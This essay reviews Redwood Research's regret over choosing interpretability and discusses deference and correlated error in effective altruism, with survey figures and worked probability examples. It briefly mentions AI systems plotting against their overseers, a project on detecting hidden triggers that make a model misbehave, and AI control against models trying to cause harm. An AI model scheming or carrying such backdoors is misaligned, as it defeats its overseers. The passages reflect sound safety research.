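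In December 2022, during a week's break in a Redwood training course on interpretability, Shlegeris asked himself whether the research was worth so much effort. He became steadily more sceptical. He and Greenblatt also tried to list problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model. For many of them, the best first project didn't involve explanations that a person could understand, and there was often an easier way to solve the problem.

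### What Redwood's experience adds

Interpretability easily passes the test in Shlegeris's anecdote. If it went as well as possible, people could look inside an AI system, see whether it was plotting against them, and choose not to deploy it if it was. The Redwood researchers had a clear story and still regretted the choice, because the story didn't cover how likely that success was or what partial success would be worth. Their question in December 2022 was more useful because it compared interpretability with other ways to solve the same problems.

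Shlegeris thinks individual projects should have faced a lower standard of backchaining. In his view, the team should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting, testing simple hypotheses and reporting what they found. They could have started with the easiest experiments that nobody had run and then moved to harder ones. Kaufman had defended similar research.

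But Shlegeris also thinks Redwood should basically not have worked on interpretability. He wishes the team had spent more time thinking about how AI was likely to develop, how quickly it would improve, and what a realistic safety plan would look like. He believes they would then have reached some of their later conclusions sooner and chosen different work. Greenblatt has no strong view on what they should have done, though he finds avoiding interpretability "pretty reasonable".

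The lessons are consistent if choosing a field needs more justification than choosing an experiment. A field can commit an organisation for years, so it is worth thinking carefully about the future before choosing one. A simple experiment may take a few days, and its result can be useful even if nobody predicted how. This resembles the distinction that Shlegeris drew in 2020 between problems and methods. Redwood's case shows that the distinction can be hard to apply, because interpretability is a problem to someone deciding which experiment to run but a method to someone deciding how to make AI safe. Redwood treated it as a promising problem when it should also have compared it with other methods.

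Shlegeris still values personal fit but thinks he misjudged his own. In 2020 he said that fit should dominate choices within a cause, and Redwood chose interpretability partly because it suited his mathematical skills. He now calls those skills "a random aspect" of himself and thinks they weren't the ones the research most needed. He still appeals to fit, though, when he says that Redwood should have used its strength in thinking about the future and about difficult trade-offs.

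Stricter backchaining also caused problems. In early 2023 the team looked for situations where studying a model's internals should have a clear advantage over observing its behaviour. Shlegeris calls this a step in the right direction, but regrets that it led them to "really weird and abstract settings". In a project on detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, they started with complicated methods, partly inspired by causal scrubbing, and took too long to discover that simple ones worked better.

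These are two people's judgements about their own organisation in hindsight, and they can't know how the alternatives would have gone. Greenblatt attributes many of the mistakes to inexperience, such as not knowing when to give up on an approach, which could have spoiled projects in any field. Other researchers remain more hopeful about interpretability, and Shlegeris still thinks it can be useful, though for different reasons than the original ones.

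Greenblatt also worries that Redwood may have overcorrected. It now favours work that seems achievable but whose benefits depend on a complicated story, and may neglect ambitious projects that would obviously matter if they succeeded. One of his examples is learning to decode the reasoning of future AI systems that think in internal numbers instead of readable text. That project has a short end-to-end story but a high chance of failure. A researcher who asked Shlegeris's question about the best possible outcome would favour it, but one looking for the easiest route to a modest improvement would probably pass it over.

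## When to rely on other people's judgement

Someone choosing between an ambitious research project and a modest one will usually know less than people who have worked in the field for years. Shlegeris thinks it is often healthy to defer to such people. He thinks EA members generally have better opinions if they have been around longer, or if their jobs make them think about the movement's questions and let them hear private discussions. But people who only defer probably won't learn the arguments that persuaded the experts, and they may be wrong about what the experts believe. They also never practise forming opinions, a skill the movement's future experts will need.

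*Dangers of deference*, a note from September 2022, describes how that last mistake can happen. People often guess what an expert believes from how the expert behaves, and adopt the guess. If the expert was only acting that way for appearances, they adopt a belief that nobody held for good reasons. Borrowed opinions also lack the detail behind the original ones. A student who expects powerful AI by 2040 only because her professor does can't tell whether a new kind of chip should change her estimate.

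### Two bad cultures

Shlegeris describes two ways a community can go wrong about deferring to others. In one, people are embarrassed to ask questions or admit that they don't follow the argument for some piece of conventional wisdom, so nobody points out its flaws. Newcomers notice that members can't explain their own beliefs, and the ones who care most about examining claims leave. Shlegeris calls this "a pretty serious problem".

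In a culture where it is shameful to believe something because a trusted person does, and where jobs that don't involve thinking about the whole picture have low status, an accountant at an AI safety organisation would have to work out her own view of AI risk or feel like a fraud. Shlegeris wants her to be able to do her job without feeling insecure because full-time researchers have better models of the world. He also wants people to gain status more from useful work than from being good at arguing about what EA should do.

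A community that tries to escape one of these cultures can easily end up in the other, because praise for independent thinking can make trusting others look lazy. Shlegeris would let people doubt a step in an argument without being seen as rejecting its conclusion. Members would gradually improve their understanding and learn which parts of their arguments are fragile. Someone who changed their mind about a detail wouldn't have to say immediately what this meant for the main question. People would build their own models of whatever parts of EA interested them, without needing a model of everything.

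He also advises people who get to question a prestigious member of EA to try to find out exactly what that person thinks and how their beliefs fit together, instead of just collecting a verdict or starting an argument. He credits Anna Salamon with the related point that if a confident student looks for cruxes with someone who turns out to know far more, the student will learn from them, whereas lecturing them might put them off EA.

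### When a whole community is wrong

These norms make it easier to question experts, but they don't determine who the experts are. Ngo objected that experience in EA improves people's opinions only where EA is right. If AI risk were not a big deal, people who had spent longer in the movement would have worse opinions about it, and they wouldn't notice because everyone around them would agree. His other example was that the Against Malaria Foundation, a mosquito-net charity long popular with EA donors, might be worse at reducing poverty than standard aid programmes.

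Shlegeris replied that he had meant experienced people were better on average. He accepted that their opinions were correlated and asked whether anything important followed from this.

One consequence is that agreement can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose eleven people judge a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that a majority is right is the chance that at least six of them are:

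*P* = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 11

If eleven people each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the chance falls to 70%, even though all eleven agree. Any mistake is then a correlated error, one that many people share because their beliefs have a common source. If the group takes its views from three independent people, with four members following one, four another and three the last, the majority is right about 78% of the time.

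Copying can still be sensible for each person who does it. Suppose one of the eleven is an expert who is right 80% of the time. Anyone else who copies her improves from 70% to 80%. But if everyone copies her, the majority is also right only 80% of the time, compared with about 93% if all eleven judge for themselves. If they first state their own impressions and then all adopt the majority's answer, each of them is right about 93% of the time. This is a good reason to keep impressions separate from overall beliefs, although real people who have read the same books will share some mistakes even if they don't copy each other.

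Ngo apologised for phrasing his objection as a "gotcha". More broadly, he found it odd to discuss only deference to other members of EA, because "EA experts" and "people with good opinions" are different groups. Asking what the most respected people in EA think may give a different answer from asking what well-informed people in general think.

David Manheim, another commenter, added that outside views are more valuable when views within EA are correlated, even if outsiders are slightly less accurate on average. Simple arithmetic supports this. If everyone in EA relies on one source that is right 70% of the time, adding a hundred members who use the same source doesn't improve the group's accuracy. But if the movement gives equal weight to that source and two independent outsiders who are each right 65% of the time, the majority of the three is right about 74% of the time. Manheim thought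 that clever people outside EA often had valuable criticisms, once members got past feeling attacked.

AI safety researchers may now find such criticism easier to avoid. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the field built its own system for producing knowledge, in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says part of the appeal is that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to stand around writing. The system lets researchers keep up with new AI models, but it also means fewer of their readers start from different assumptions.

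### Whether to accept the risk

The commenter Linch wondered whether EA should accept the risk that its members might all be wrong together. Investors fund start-ups with strange ideas because they back many start-ups, and the failures are mostly unrelated. Perhaps the world has a similar portfolio of movements that try to do good, and each should follow its own assumptions as well as it can. Linch compared EA to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that had important similarities to EA and lost out to its rivals. Mohism may still have been a good attempt, and it might have achieved little if its followers had compromised too much. Linch warned that the comment might not make sense.

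Ngo answered that start-ups are eventually tested against reality, but a mistaken movement might not fail, because doing good and raising money are not strongly correlated. It could instead draw more and more resources into the wrong thing. He also thought EA had done far too little analysis to start conceding that it couldn't reduce the risk. His reply is strongest for work on the distant future. A charity that gives out mosquito nets can at least count cases of malaria, but donors who fund research on future AI have to judge it largely by the arguments that might be mistaken.

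### Whether deference had grown

Shlegeris worried about this partly because he thought EA had become more deferential. He spent a lot of time with Stanford's EA club in 2015 and 2016. He remembers its members as utilitarians who found EA interesting but didn't know whom in it to trust, and who couldn't decide whether to give to AMF, an animal charity or MIRI. The main organisations disagreed so much that some of them had to be wrong, which constantly reminded the students to think for themselves. By 2020 longtermism was clearly the dominant view, and Shlegeris rarely met people who were wholehearted about utilitarianism but openly sceptical of the EA "establishment".

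David Moss, who helps run the annual EA Survey, agreed that many members were highly deferential but doubted that they had become more so. He thought a clearer consensus had only made their deference easier to see. In the early years, some people had thought harder about basic questions because there was no agreed position to adopt. Others had deferred to GiveWell or to Giving What We Can, an organisation then devoted to poverty, and had regarded MIRI as a crazy fringe. He guessed this was more common outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He also thought the culture rewarded deference, since people who shared the experts' views found it easier to get respect, jobs and grants.

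Shlegeris replied with the good point that AI safety researchers disagreed about which problems mattered, so there was no consensus to defer to, yet people in the field seemed much less inclined to argue with each other than his friends at Stanford had been. If Moss's explanation were complete, they would have argued just as much. But arguing about AI safety takes more technical knowledge than a student debate about charities, which could keep people quiet even if they were no more deferential.

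Ngo expected something like this to happen as EA became more professional. He thought scepticism about accepted ideas might matter less than coming up with new ones, because EA hadn't yet thought of most of the concepts it needed to understand the future. He wanted experienced people to publish even tentative or wacky ideas, so that others would have more to disagree with.

Both sides of the dispute relied on impressions, and later comments haven't settled it. In July 2025 Noah Birnbaum commented on the post that people at the University of Chicago had a healthy level of scepticism about EA beliefs, though he added that he might just be judging by what he was used to.

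In the Redwood Research podcast, recorded around the same time, Greenblatt was less happy with the people who want to work on AI safety. Many seemed to him "very ill-informed", like biologists who misunderstand the basics of evolution. Shlegeris gave the example of people who confuse giving an AI system the right goals with making sure it can't do much harm if its goals are wrong. They estimated that a couple of dozen people have the concepts needed for a detailed discussion. Shlegeris had feared this would happen if people deferred too much, but it could also be because the field has no textbook. Greenblatt would like it to have one.

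### What surveys have found

Since 2022, EA Survey respondents have rated on a five-point scale how far they agree that EA "should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, rather than embrace contrarian views". Jamie Elsey and Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* that 23% agreed and 46% disagreed in the 2022 survey, which had about 3,000 respondents. Highly engaged members agreed less than others, even when the analysis adjusted for factors such as age, gender and how long people had been involved.

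The 2024 survey had about 1,850 respondents. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that average agreement with the statement had fallen by about a tenth of a point. People who gave AI risk a high priority were more likely to disagree with it.

These answers don't show that EA members think for themselves, because someone who accepts everything a contrarian AI researcher believes would also disagree with the statement. The results fit Ngo's worry at least as well as they fit independent thinking, since the most committed members are the least willing to defer to outsiders. The answers also can't settle the dispute between Shlegeris and Moss, because nobody asked the question in 2015.

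A smaller survey asked people directly whom they trusted on AI timelines, meaning estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quoted timelines had worked out their own, and that people might be treating each other's estimates as independent evidence when all of them came from the same ten or so people.

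*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, with the option of naming themselves. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky followed, each about twice as popular as the people further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall picture.

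The names were more varied than Clarke had expected, but some were less independent than they looked. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments, and suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to those named more often.

The number of people who named themselves also surprised Clarke, who thought some might have done so because it is "cool" to have an inside view. Respondents chose to take part and had to decide for themselves how much checking made a view their own. The survey is decent evidence that a few people had a lot of influence on this group, but it can't show how representative the group was of EA.

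### Pressure to think for yourself

It can be embarrassing to lack an inside view if having one is considered cool. Nanda writes in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that when he was entering the field, people told him he needed an inside view. He took this to mean that he had to work out alone, before he graduated, whether AI safety mattered and which research was best. Since the experts disagreed, he thought he would have to work out which of them were wrong. The task made him so anxious that he almost gave up on the field.

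Doing the work helped Nanda. He took three internships in different kinds of safety research and asked researchers how their projects were supposed to reduce the risk. One researcher at OpenAI described starting without clear views and forming them gradually. Nanda later joined Anthropic to work on interpretability, although he still had big gaps in his understanding. He compares forming an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes years and usually covers an easier question than whether AGI threatens humanity.

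Shlegeris is "pretty unconvinced" that people should form inside views for the sake of more accurate beliefs, since it is fairly easy to find someone cleverer who has thought about a question for longer. He thinks the main benefits are motivation and better research, because a researcher makes many small decisions that depend on knowing why the work matters. In his example, ten good researchers all believe different things. An outsider should perhaps give each a 10% chance of being right, but will get more done by choosing one and working as if that person were right. Nanda similarly tries to form his own views, but defers a lot when he makes big decisions.

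Nanda thinks the community does benefit when people form their own views, but that this benefit is worth at most 5% of his effort. One reader disagreed, arguing that the case for AI safety had been underdeveloped two years earlier and had improved because many more people had worked out their own views and published them. Nanda replied that this benefit might be small once it was divided among everyone who tried. He wanted to judge it by how much the community would lose if the least enthusiastic people stopped, and he guessed they were also the least likely to make a major contribution. He wasn't confident of this, but the reader thought he had made good points and was no longer sure either way.

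Nanda's reply makes sense for people who find the effort miserable. But newcomers can't always tell whether they will be good at it, so they probably need to try for a while before giving up.

### How much to defer

How much to defer also depends on what a person is trying to do. One commenter on *Dangers of deference* thought that researchers who want to make new discoveries should be especially reluctant to defer on their own subject, and that when someone they trust holds a surprising view, they should look into the same questions and reach their own conclusion. A donor with money to give away this year has less reason to wait until they have formed their own view. Edo Arad made a similar point under Shlegeris's post, saying that an academic who studies welfare policy with EA funding can just do the research well, without also deciding whether it is the most important thing to study.

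Even people in the same role disagree about how much to defer. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) accepts that donors often do best to follow GiveWell, because evaluating charities is hard and benefits from a full-time team. But he often meets highly involved members of the EA community who still defer on their choice of cause or career without having looked into it.

Others in that debate thought people deferred too little. They argued that when you decide what to do, a belief doesn't deserve extra weight just because it's yours, and that most people give their own beliefs far too much. Someone who thinks a long-standing EA practice is foolish may have missed something that others noticed, perhaps after years on the question. This is persuasive about malaria, where specialists know many facts that a donor doesn't, but less so about how much animals matter compared with people, where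 years of study don't give anyone the same kind of advantage.

Nanda suggests asking how much feedback an expert gets from the world. He would rarely disagree with mathematicians about mathematics, because they find out when a proof fails, but he is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers. He would also trust a Cambridge professor about a theorem more than about how to teach it.

Giving everyone's conclusion equal weight can go wrong even when all the people involved are sensible. Suppose Ana and Ben both start out thinking a project has a 20% chance of success, which is odds of 1 to 4. Ana interviews users, and what she learns multiplies the odds by 8, so she is now at 2 to 1, or 67%. Ben runs some tests that multiply the odds by 4, which leaves him at 50%. If Ana averages the two figures, she drops to about 58%. But if the interviews and the tests are independent evidence,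 she should use both:

1/4 × 8 × 4 = 8

The odds are 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Ben's lower estimate should make Ana more confident, but she can know this only by asking where he started and what he found. If he had only read her interviews, she would be counting them twice. This is a good argument for Shlegeris's advice to ask how a person's beliefs fit together.

### What Shlegeris took from MIRI and Christiano

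Shlegeris's own work shows how hard it can be to separate borrowed beliefs from independent ones. When Redwood started, it focused on safety methods that would keep working however capable AI became. In the Redwood Research podcast, he attributes this partly to MIRI's attitude, which he and his colleagues had adopted along with much else. But he also thought other people were likely to neglect the problems of vastly superhuman AI, so nobody would solve them by default. Greenblatt adds that Christiano had argued for aiming at such methods, at least in theoretical alignment work.

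Shlegeris now thinks this is "very much not" how they should do the research. He puts more emphasis on AI systems that are powerful enough to automate AI research but not wildly more powerful, because he thinks the risk of catastrophe could still go up or down a lot at that stage.

He says at one point that the earlier focus was a mistake "to some extent", but also that it made more sense when AGI looked further away. As language models improved, it became clearer how AI agents would work, and the nearer problems became more attractive. That is a reasonable defence, since a good decision can look wrong after the facts change. But it doesn't show how much the original argument would have persuaded him if he hadn't come from MIRI.

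He also says that he would have quickly understood the case for AI control if he had heard it in mid-2021. AI control is the attempt to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to. If so, he probably missed the idea mainly because nobody around him had made the argument. The example of the eleven judges doesn't include this disadvantage of thinking alike, because the judges already know which question to answer.

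Christiano's influence was more useful. From mid-2021 Shlegeris read through Christiano's old blog posts in detail, and Greenblatt did the same later that year. Shlegeris considers this a big part of how they learned to think about AI safety, and says that talking to Christiano was also very helpful. Greenblatt thinks the conversations mattered more than the reading, and says Christiano feels that most of his blogging wasn't very useful, because people either ignored the ideas or would have reinvented them anyway. Shlegeris didn't adopt everything he read, and isn't sure he accepts Christiano's argument about theoretical work.
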